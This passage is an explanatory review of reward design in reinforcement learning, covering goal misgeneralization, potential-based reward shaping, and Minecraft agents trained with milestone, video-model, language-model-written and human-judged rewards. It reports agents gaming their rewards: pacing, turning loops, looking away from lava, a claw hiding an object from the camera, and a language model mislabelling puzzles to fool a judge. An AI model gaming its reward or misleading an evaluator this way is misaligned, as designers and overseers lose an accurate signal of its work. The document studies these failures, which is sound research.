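In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward and gained it nothing. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The researchers plot a much lower return in the test mazes than in training, but they don't report how many keys were wasted.

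They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still navigates the maze well, but it behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its reward defined. They suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests and was correlated with reward in training. They infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, and accept that other goals might explain it equally well.

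### A wrong reward or the wrong training worlds?

The key collector and the agent with the useless furnace both do more than the task requires, but for different reasons. Langosco and colleagues distinguish badly specified rewards, under which unwanted behaviour scores well, from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

| Behaviour | Score on the training reward | Where it happens | What to change |
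|---|---|---|---|
| Building a useless furnace for 32 points | High | In the training worlds | The reward |
| Leaving the crafting table behind, at γ = 0.999 | Low | In the training worlds | Exploration or practice |
| Collecting useless keys | Low | In worlds unlike those in training | The range of training worlds |

If the agent leaves the table behind only because it hasn't learned the better route yet, the cause is neither a badly specified reward nor goal misgeneralization. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the reward would be badly specified, because leaving the table would then give the higher return.

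More varied training often helps with goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a game where the coin is normally at the far right of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that agents ran to the end and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

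In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Ordinary training kept producing agents that collected keys for their own sake until about 10% of the mazes had more keys than chests.

Training may never correct a rare failure, because it hardly affects the average return. Suppose an agent loses half its possible return in mazes with too many keys, and these make up 1% of training. If all mazes offer similar returns, its average is only about 0.5% below the best possible.

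Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that choose training mazes by the agent's regret:

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in mazes with few chests, so it gets more practice there. The researchers prove that if training keeps the agent's highest regret across all possible mazes close to the lowest achievable value, the agent will do nearly as well as possible in any new mixture of those mazes.

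In practice, the result depended on how well the program could estimate the best possible return. The ACCEL method keeps the mazes with the highest regret and makes altered copies of them. Given the exact best return for each maze, it prevented key collecting at every nonzero share of key-rich mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000. When it instead used the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze, it did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely score well by chance where chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and hid the agent's mistakes.

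The method also assumes the reward is right. If the method chose Minecraft worlds by regret under MineRL's reward, an agent that found ingots and skipped the furnace would appear to be 32 points short. It could then select more worlds with ingots in chests and train the agent to build furnaces it doesn't need.

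## Can shaping speed learning without changing the goal?

Shaping can speed up learning without changing the best policy if every extra reward is the change in a score that depends on the agent's state. The designer has to discount that score correctly and return it to zero when the episode ends. Ordinary milestone rewards in Minecraft nearly follow this rule, but they leave out the discount and don't return the score to zero at the end.

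### Rewards that cancel out

The rule grew out of failures such as one reported in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). A simulated cyclist being trained to reach a goal received a reward for driving towards it but no penalty for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a numerical example. The agent loses 1 point for every move, and the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and returns. By repeating this forever, it can earn more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

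Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s (the agent's full situation) a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential in the cycling example rises by 3 with each move forward, shaping still adds 3 points on the way out but subtracts 3 on the way back. The round trip then has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

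The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. With three steps and discounting, the sum is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain. For an episode of N steps,

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start)

The agent can't influence Φ(start), because it hasn't acted yet. If Φ(end) is zero, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the best one stays the best. The sum holds for any sequence of events, so it also holds on average in a game with chance.

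Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy look best in some task. A designer who knows more about the task can sometimes use such a reward safely, as Zhai and colleagues did with checkpoints that every route passes in the same order.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example of how shaping can change the goal when final states have nonzero potential. An agent starts from a potential of 0 and chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of γ, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent will prefer the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

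Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original choice between 0 and 100. Grześ points out that removing the shaping reward from the last step is not enough, because the states just before the end could have unequal potentials and cause the same error.

The rule applies wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another.

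### Paying for distance

Distance rewards are the simplest use of the theorem. The potential is the negative of the distance to the target, so it rises as the agent approaches. A scheme that rewards the agent for approaching but gives no penalty for retreating does not meet the theorem's condition.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) calculates how much reward an agent can collect from this mistake on a small grid. An agent that steps back and forth between two neighbouring cells, turning round each time, completes a loop in six actions. At γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever yields about 2.0 points, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal is less than 1. In 20 training runs with such a bonus, none of the agents learned the task.

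MineRL's dense version of Navigate pays the signed change in distance instead.

**Example – pacing in front of the target**

An agent walks one metre towards the marked block and one metre back, taking five steps each way, and never stops. The discount factor is 0.999.

| Reward rule | Value of pacing for ever |
|---|---|
| 1 point per metre of approach, no charge for retreat | 100 |
| Signed change in distance | 0.5 |

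The walking speed is invented, and the values are arithmetic, counted from the agent's first payment. The block itself pays 100 points.

The remaining half point comes from discounting, because the agent receives each gain five steps before the matching loss. Navigate uses the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the factor γ. Compared with exact shaping, this subtracts (1 − γ) × distance at every step, or 0.064 points at 64 metres. The penalty gives the agent a slight reason to hurry and is unlikely to do harm in this task.

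Navigate also departs from the rule at the end of an episode, because an agent that never arrives keeps its points for the distance it covered.

### The agents that kept turning round

Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, found a loop that their agents had learned. The agents moved through simulated buildings, looking for the place where a given photo was taken. They used a reward from earlier work with these parts:

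- 5 points for stopping within a metre of the goal, and 5 more for facing it within 25 degrees.
- The signed change in walking distance to the goal.
- The signed change in the angle to the goal, in radians, paid only within a metre of it.
- A charge of 0.01 points per step.

Because the angle reward applied only inside the one-metre circle, the agent could collect it repeatedly. It entered the circle, turned towards the goal and earned points. It then left, turned back outside the circle, where turning carried no extra penalty, and went in again. It could repeat this until the episode ran out of time, since the episode ended early only if the agent chose to stop.

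A half-turn towards the goal earns π points, or about 3.1. Suppose each loop takes 20 steps and includes one rewarded half-turn. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the agent would earn about 147 points after step penalties, compared with 10 for stopping in the right place and facing the right way. The loop length is hypothetical, but a single 30-degree turn towards the goal earns about 50 times the penalty for a step.

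Yadav and colleagues repaired the reward by treating the angle as π everywhere outside the circle. An agent still earns points for turning towards the goal, but it loses them all when it leaves. They trained the same large model with each reward:

| Reward | Success | Success weighted by path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5% | 44.1% |
| Repaired | 82.0% | 58.7% |

These figures probably understate the damage, because Yadav and colleagues report each agent's results from its best point in training. With the original reward, the agent began to exploit the loop after about 300 million steps. Its training reward then rose steeply while its success rate fell.

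In a smaller model, the repair improved path efficiency from 27.9% to 33.5% but left the success rate almost unchanged. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the fault because it appears only when training is large enough. A reward can therefore pass a short test and still contain a loop.

The repaired reward isn't exact potential-based shaping either. It has no discount factor, and an agent that stops while facing the goal keeps its points for turning. This does little harm here because the designers wanted the agent to finish facing the goal.

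### Milestones as a potential

A milestone schedule fits the same pattern. Let Φ be the total value of the items the agent has obtained so far in the episode. With MineRL's reward values, Φ starts at 0, rises to 1 with the first log and 3 with the first planks, and reaches 547 with the iron pickaxe. When the agent obtains a new item, the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals that item's reward.

This potential depends on what happened earlier in the episode, because the agent may have used up the log. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the history of states, and the middle terms cancel as before.

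Exact shaping differs from an ordinary schedule in what happens after the payment.

**Example – a log on loan**

An agent obtains a log worth 1 point, and the episode ends 1,000 steps later. The discount factor is 0.999.

| When | Shaping reward | Value when the agent gets the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the log | +0.999 | +0.999 |
| Each of the next 999 steps | −0.001 | −0.631 in all |
| The episode ends | −1 | −0.368 |
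| Total | | 0 |

The agent gets its feedback at once, as it would from an ordinary milestone reward. It then loses a small amount of reward at each step, and finally loses the original point as well.

Ordinary schedules never take back the point they give for a milestone, so they change the goal from getting a diamond to collecting the items on the list. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that one-time bonuses in general stop an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly but can still change which course of action it prefers.

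The steady policy A and the risky policy B compared earlier show the difference. Suppose the real task gives reward only for a diamond, worth 1,024 points, rewards are not discounted, and the agent loses its milestone total at the end.

| Reward rule | Policy A, never a diamond | Policy B, a diamond in 40% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| MineRL schedule | 547 | 639.8 |
| Equal payments | 11 | 7.8 |
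| Diamond reward, milestones repaid | 0 | 409.6 |

Under the last rule, B would still beat A even if B found a diamond in only 1% of episodes. The milestone amounts no longer affect the ranking, so the designer can choose them purely to help learning.

Deducting the bonus later in the episode also removes the reason to build a useless furnace. The furnace's 32 points then net to zero, and building it still delays the diamond.

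An ordinary milestone schedule can still work in some worlds. The list ends with a diamond, so a policy that completes it also reaches the goal. Maximizing milestone reward and getting the diamond become different objectives when an agent has to choose between reliable early items and an uncertain diamond, or when it can skip a listed item. A designer who values the earlier items for themselves should include them in the task's own reward.

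### Why repayment needs the discount as well

Subtracting the shaping reward at the end of an episode without also making a small deduction at each step can make matters worse, because the agent then gains by delaying the end of the episode.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a diamond and 1 point for each of the 11 earlier items. It has all 11 items and is standing next to a diamond. Taking the diamond would end the episode, and the agent would gain 1 point but lose the 11 it had earned, for a net loss of 10. If it waited 1,000 steps first, discounting at γ = 0.999 would shrink this loss to about 3.7, so the agent does better by leaving the diamond in the ground.

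The per-step penalty removes this advantage. The agent loses 0.011 points on each step it waits, which adds up to about 7.0 points after discounting. The total for waiting is now −10.6, so taking the diamond at once is better by 0.6 points, exactly the same margin as under the original reward.

Even the exact version gives a reward of −10 for the final step, when the agent succeeds. That step looks bad in isolation, so a learner with poor predictions could learn to avoid diamonds. Multiplying all the milestone values by 0.05 would keep the guarantee and change the final reward to +0.45. MineRL's values avoid the problem without rescaling, because the final reward is 1,024 − 547 = 477.

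### Help that wears off

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as starting the agent with value estimates based on the potential. This kind of shaping helps because the designer is in effect giving the agent a first guess at how promising each situation is.

The surprise formula used for credit assignment leads to the same result. Once the agent has learned accurate values for the shaped task, they equal the original values minus the potential. Its surprise is then

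r + [γΦ(next) − Φ(now)] + γ[V(next) − Φ(next)] − [V(now) − Φ(now)] = r + γV(next) − V(now)

All the potentials cancel, and the agent learns from the same surprises as it would without shaping.

In Minecraft, this could be a serious drawback. At first, an agent that gets a log earns nearly a full point more than it predicted, so it chops more trees. The shaping stops helping once the agent learns to predict that it will lose the point later. If it still hasn't found a diamond by then, the original task gives it no reason to prefer a log to an empty inventory.

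An ordinary milestone reward does not wear off in this way. The agent keeps receiving reward for collecting logs however many episodes pass without a diamond, so it has a lasting reason to practise. The designer therefore has to weigh keeping the goal unchanged against encouraging the agent more steadily. Exact shaping is easier to justify when the agent reaches the goal fairly early or already has some skill from imitation.

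*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) raises the related objection that, when a task rewards only reaching the goal, a final potential of zero gives every failed episode the same return. An agent that made an iron pickaxe before failing scores no higher than one that died beside its first tree. The paper's method keeps non-zero final potentials, which gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

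Another option is to fade out the shaping rewards during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm called PIES that does this, leaving only the original task's reward by the end. A Minecraft agent could start with ordinary milestone rewards and finish with a reward for the diamond alone. This would work only if the agent was obtaining diamonds often enough by then, since otherwise it would have little or no reward to learn from.

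### Reward machines

A reward machine lets the designer write down the stages of a task and derive a potential from them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of stages, with rules for moving between them and for the reward at each stage. A separate function detects events in the game, such as picking up an item, and passes them to the machine.

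The running example is a robot that delivers coffee in an office. In the machine's first stage, the robot earns no reward. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to a stage where reaching the office earns 1 point. If the robot breaks a decoration at any time, the episode ends with no reward.

The agent's policy takes the current stage as input along with the agent's surroundings, so being in the office with coffee is a different situation from being there without it, even if the room looks the same. In Minecraft, the stage could record which milestones an agent has already reached.

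The machine can also count, but only up to a fixed limit, by using a separate stage for each number. For example, it could track the 11 cobblestones needed for a stone pickaxe and a furnace.

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how to derive shaping rewards from the stages of a reward machine. The program treats the machine as a small decision problem, calculates the value of each stage with value iteration, and uses those values as the potential.

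**Example – a machine for a diamond**

A machine has four stages, and only the diamond pays, with 1 point. The discount factor is 0.9.

| What the agent needs next | Value of the stage | Charge for a step without progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.729 | 0.073 |
| Stone | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Iron | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Diamond | 1 | 0.1 |

A step that completes a stage earns a total of 0. For wood, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. For the diamond, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the shaping term subtracts a potential of 1. Every other step earns a negative total, so the best policy takes as few of those steps as possible.

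An agent that never finds wood loses a total of 0.729 in discounted reward, and so does an agent that finds wood at once and then stops making progress. The machine's goal is therefore unchanged: it still gives no credit for an unfinished list.

The tiny game treats every stage as one move, even though chopping a tree can take seconds and finding a diamond many minutes. A designer could add stages or estimate the real times, but that requires knowledge that isn't available to the machine.

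Toro Icarte and colleagues tested several ways of using reward machines, including on Minecraft-like grids. They found that agents learned from less experience and ended with better policies. The gains don't all come from shaping, because the methods also split tasks into parts and let the agent reuse each experience as if it had happened at another stage of the task.

*ARM-FM* (2025) tested a reward machine in Craftium, a 3D game platform inspired by Minecraft. The agent had to collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond in a new world each episode. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, made negligible progress when rewarded only for the diamond. With a reward machine generated by an AI model, it consistently learned the whole sequence. This is good evidence for rewarding stages, but the experiment didn't compare the theorem's form of shaping with an ordinary milestone schedule.

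### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for any potential, so designers need another way to choose one that helps. Ng and colleagues suggest using an estimate of each state's value under the best policy. If the estimate were exact, the best achievable shaped return would be zero from every state, and the agent would only have to learn which actions avoid a loss.

One of their test tasks resembles a chain of milestones. An agent on a grid had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential used the number of flags collected, n, and an estimate of the time needed, t:

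Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated time. This suggests setting milestone values by how much of the task each item completes, rather than by how impressive the item is.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the value of a future diamond doubles about every 35 seconds as the agent gets closer to it. MineRL's cumulative reward also roughly doubles with each item, so it would make a plausible potential if each item came about 35 seconds after the last. The search for a diamond takes much longer than that.

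Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential matters. Their agents saw only a small area around them and had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a gap in a line of lava. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest walking route. The researchers ran each version ten times.

Agents with the walking-route potential learned faster than agents with no shaping or with the straight-line potential, though the weakest comparison only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The straight-line potential was not detectably better than no shaping. It can lead an agent towards the lava instead of the gap, much as the direct route to ore in Minecraft may run through a lava pool.

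Because the potential was negative during the episode and zero at the end, an agent that stepped into lava was also rewarded as if it had covered its remaining distance to the goal. Halfway across, this earned about 0.5 points, while the best safe step earned about 0.12. Falling into lava was still worse over the whole episode, because the agent missed the goal reward. But agents early in training also learn from immediate rewards, and those with the straight-line potential died more than twice as often during that period.

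A positive potential, such as a milestone total, has the opposite effect. An agent that dies loses all its accumulated shaping reward at once, so death looks bad immediately. The disadvantage is that the agent also loses this reward when it succeeds.

Some failures remain unexplained. On a similar grid with walls instead of lava, several agents with the walking-route potential and a five-by-five view got stuck in loops and never learned. The potential gave them a small reward for standing still, which looked like a possible cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that agents lost points for standing still, but the loops continued.

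According to Brown University's lecture slides on shaping (2024), a badly chosen potential can waste exploration and slow learning, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. This doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will learn that policy in the time available, or behave safely before then.

### Time limits

A time limit can let an agent keep some shaping reward that it would otherwise have to give back. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential unchanged when time ran out, and calculated that the resulting error after 324 steps at γ = 0.99 was at most about 4% of the largest potential. ObtainDiamond lasts 18,000 steps, so at γ = 0.999 the error is negligible when discounted back to the start of the episode.

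Leaving shaping points undeducted at the time limit matters more to an agent near the end. With one minute left, an agent that builds a useless furnace and never loses the 32 points it received gains about 9.6 points in present value. Deducting all 32 points at the time limit removes this gain. The agent also needs some way to tell how much time is left, or the deduction will seem random.

### A wrong reward stays wrong

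Exact shaping protects the agent from some mistakes in the milestones. If the software counts a false crafting table, the agent receives a point but loses it by the end of the episode. A false table is then worth less than a real one that leads to a diamond. The agent may still waste time on false tables early in training.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it does not correct mistakes in the task's own reward. If the task rewarded the agent for every increase in the number of diamonds it held, and the episode continued afterwards, the best policy would still be to repeatedly drop a diamond and pick it up again.

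## Do learned, human-judged or machine-written rewards avoid these failures?

No source of rewards tried so far fully avoids these failures. A model trained on video can reward an agent for milking a cow without a hand-written formula, and a language model can write reward code and correct it after a bad run. But an agent can still exploit gaps in the video model, the reward code or a human's judgment.

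### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Most designers write a reward, train an agent on it, look at the result and change the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design a reward for a task with a known solution. All 30 had worked with reinforcement learning or studied it in depth, and most were doctoral students.

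The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward amounts, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

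A reward of 1 point for each step without hunger, and nothing else, would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added other rewards. Just over half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid.

**Example – an agent that never leaves the water**

One participant chose these amounts:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
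|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Although the best situation has the highest reward and the worst has the lowest, an agent standing at the water earns 0.3 points per step just by drinking. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty, and it then loses a point for every hungry step on the way back. By rough arithmetic, the average trip loses one or two points.

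Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. The figures for the trip come from arithmetic.

Most participants (83%) set the reward amounts by asking how good each situation was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The reward behind MineRL's furnace loop has the same weakness, since 32 points is sensible for one furnace but not for the same furnace 47 times.

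Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had already tried a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted.

In a separate test, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 versions of the reward. The ranking of the rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (the correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order). The discount factors of VPT and DreamerV3 are much closer together than these two, and the study covers one small game, so it's unclear how far the result applies to Minecraft schedules.

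*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes catching such mistakes by measuring how closely a reward's ranking of sets of runs matches a person's. This could show, for example, that equal rewards rank the steady policy A above the diamond-finding policy B. The result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

### Scoring video against an instruction

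Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, replaced the hand-written formula with MineCLIP, the video model that Plan4MC later used to reward milking and shearing. They collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube and took 640,000 clips of 16 seconds each, along with transcripts of the words spoken in them. They trained the model to give a high score to a clip paired with its own transcript and a low score to mismatched pairs.

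The designer writes the goal as a sentence, such as an instruction to shear a sheep. MineCLIP then scores how well the agent's last 16 frames match the sentence, and that score becomes the reward. The designer doesn't need to measure distances or count items.

Fan and colleagues compared this reward with a hand-written dense reward and with a single reward for success:

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written | Success only |
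|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

MineCLIP clearly helps compared with rewarding success alone, but it didn't completely replace the coded reward, because its agents also received the success reward on these eight tasks.

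The comparison between MineCLIP and hand-written rewards is less clear. The mean success rate was 37% with MineCLIP and 45% with hand-written rewards. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and call the two comparable. But with only eight tasks and wide variation between training runs, their test could easily have missed a real difference.

Small changes to the model had large effects. Agents rewarded by a version of MineCLIP that averaged the 16 frames, ignoring their order, never learned to hunt a cow. Agents rewarded by the original CLIP model, which was trained on ordinary pictures, never succeeded at any of the eight tasks. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's scores misled the agents because Minecraft's animals look too different from real ones.

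Four other tasks, including digging a hole and laying a carpet, had no coded test of success. For these, the researchers used MineCLIP both as the whole reward and to judge success. If an agent found a view that wrongly earned a high score, they would have counted the attempt as a success.

To test how well MineCLIP detects success, people selected 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of each task. MineCLIP's labels matched theirs with scores between 97 and 100 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement, so it can separate typical successes from typical failures. The test is less informative about agents trained to raise MineCLIP's score, because their training rewards them for finding the unusual views that MineCLIP gets wrong.

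A video model would also have trouble detecting some of the Minecraft failures described earlier. VPT's false crafting table appears in the inventory like a real one, so a model given only the screen image could not easily tell them apart.

### Reward code that a language model revises

A coded reward is easier to inspect than a video model's score, and a language model can now write the code. In Auto MC-Reward, a system from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, the language model GPT-4 does three jobs:

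1. As the designer, it reads a description of the task and writes a reward function in Python. The function can use the distance to visible blocks, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and its past positions.
2. As the critic, it checks the code for errors and sends it back if necessary, up to three times.
3. After the agent has trained on the reward, it acts as the analyser. It reads the end of ten failed runs, suggests why they failed and passes its advice to the designer.

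The code has two parts, and the system uses only their signs:

reward = sign(sparse) + 0.1 × sign(dense)

The sparse part of the reward covers success and serious failures such as death, while the dense part covers progress along the way. Li and colleagues fixed the sizes of both parts so that the language model would not have to adjust them.

They describe three revisions of the reward for an agent searching underground for diamond ore:

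1. The first version rewarded movement. The agent walked back and forth to collect the reward, so the language model changed the code to favour places the agent had not visited.
2. The agent kept dying in lava, even though it already lost reward when its health fell. The language model added a penalty for keeping lava in view.
3. The agent learned to look up or down, which took the lava out of view and stopped the penalty but also kept it from exploring. The language model then added a limit on the viewing angle. After that, the agent turned left or right to avoid the lava and carried on searching.

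Both the pacing and the looking away are exploits that agents learned, rather than loopholes that people found by reading the code. The looking away came from the fix for lava, so a designer needs to test each fix as carefully as the original reward.

Fixing the sizes of the rewards doesn't prevent loops either. With Li and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 0.1 points per step needs only 11 steps to match the 1 point for success. For finding trees, the language model wrote a reward that adds points when the agent gets closer and subtracts them when it moves away, regardless of how much the distance changes.

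**Example – creeping forward and sprinting back**

An agent can creep four metres towards a tree in 60 steps or sprint the same distance in 15. Each step closer earns 0.1 points, each step away costs 0.1, and reaching the tree earns 1 point and ends the episode.

| Behaviour | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Sprint to the tree | 2.3 |
| Creep to the tree | 5.1 |
| Creep forward and sprint back, for ever | 7.1 |

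With the sign alone, slow progress earns more than fast progress, and never arriving earns the most.

This loophole is theoretical. The step counts are approximate, and the returns are calculated rather than measured. Li and colleagues' agents reached the tree in 73.4% of attempts, so most attempts did not get stuck in such a loop.

A reward for completing stages, like the AI-written reward machine in *ARM-FM*, leaves less to collect by pacing.

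Li and colleagues compared their system with other rewards on three tasks. All the agents that trained by reinforcement learning used the same algorithm:

| Training | Find diamond ore | Reach a tree | Reach a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Reward for success only | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Curiosity (reward for unfamiliar places) | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| MineCLIP | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
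| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

The agent started the diamond task underground with an iron pickaxe. To succeed, it only had to get within two blocks of visible ore, not mine it.

MineCLIP did well above ground, where it gave a higher reward when a tree was visible. Underground, most scenes look alike, so its scores gave the agent little guidance.

A designer who judged the rewards by survival alone would have picked the worst one. The agent rewarded only for success had by far the lowest death rate underground, at 1.5% compared with 45.2% for Auto MC-Reward, because it hardly moved. Videos showed agents stuck looking upwards, unable to break the blocks in their way.

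The revisions mattered more than the first draft. With the designer's code alone, the agent found diamond ore in 35.1% of attempts, worse than imitation without any reward. Adding the critic raised this to 40.5%, and adding the analyser as well raised it to 45.2%. Li and colleagues' table gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. They describe one mistake a critic can catch, where the code penalises "magma" but the game calls the block "lava".

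The researchers also used the system to improve four steps in the full chain from log to diamond. In forests, the share of attempts that produced a diamond rose from 28.8% with imitation to 36.5%. On plains, where the imitation agent couldn't obtain logs, it rose from 0% to 28.1%. These agents had already learned from about 153 hours of play by a scripted Minecraft agent, so they used the rewards to refine existing skills rather than to learn the whole chain.

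The analyser receives only the last 32 steps of a failed run, which is 1.6 seconds of play. That is enough to identify a fall into lava, but not a much earlier mistake, such as leaving the crafting table at the top of a shaft. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the short window makes long-term failures hard to analyse.

### Human judges

Some goals are hard to express in code. The BASALT contests, which grew out of MineRL, set four such tasks, including finding a cave and building a house in a village. Human judges watched recordings of different agents and chose the one that had done better. In the 2022 contest, the judges rated human players well above the best entry.

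People can notice flaws the designer never listed, such as a house with no door. Fan and colleagues describe human scoring as precise but more expensive than a learned model. It is also too slow for a person to judge every step when an agent needs millions of steps of practice.

BASALT's judges compared finished agents, but when a person's verdict is used as the training reward, an agent can learn to influence it. Dharna and colleagues describe a case where a person watched a simulated claw on a screen and rewarded it for handling an object. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be handling it. Like the Minecraft agent that looked away from lava, this agent earned reward by changing what was visible.

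A language model judge can make similar mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model described simple puzzles as needing advanced skills in its comments, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. In Minecraft, the equivalent would be to judge an agent by what it can do with an item rather than by how the item looks on the screen.

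### Working out what the builder wants

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share the same reward, but only the person knows the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a simplified version of Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see.

The reward depends on the number of blocks that still need placing or breaking:

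reward = changes needed before − changes needed after

A correct change earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. Apart from the missing discount factor, this is potential-based shaping, so the assistant can't gain by placing and breaking the same block repeatedly.

The reward has a different problem early in training. If the assistant's change is correct with probability p, its expected reward is

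p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever the assistant is wrong more than half the time, as it usually is early in training. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, which learned to build almost nothing, but this was a failure to learn rather than reward hacking.

The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the person's goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The algorithm then uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions and choose among them.

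To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They built one from 18 recorded sessions with five people, combined with a planning program. They then tested three assistants with this simulated builder:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
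| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. When the assistant had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

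An ordinary milestone reward has no equivalent of this. If a MineRL agent builds a useless furnace, its reward gives a person no way to show that they wanted a diamond instead.

The method still needs a correct reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate one because each training house had an exact plan. For a goal such as building an attractive house, someone would first have to decide how to score the result. How well the assistant works also depends on how closely the simulated person resembles real people.

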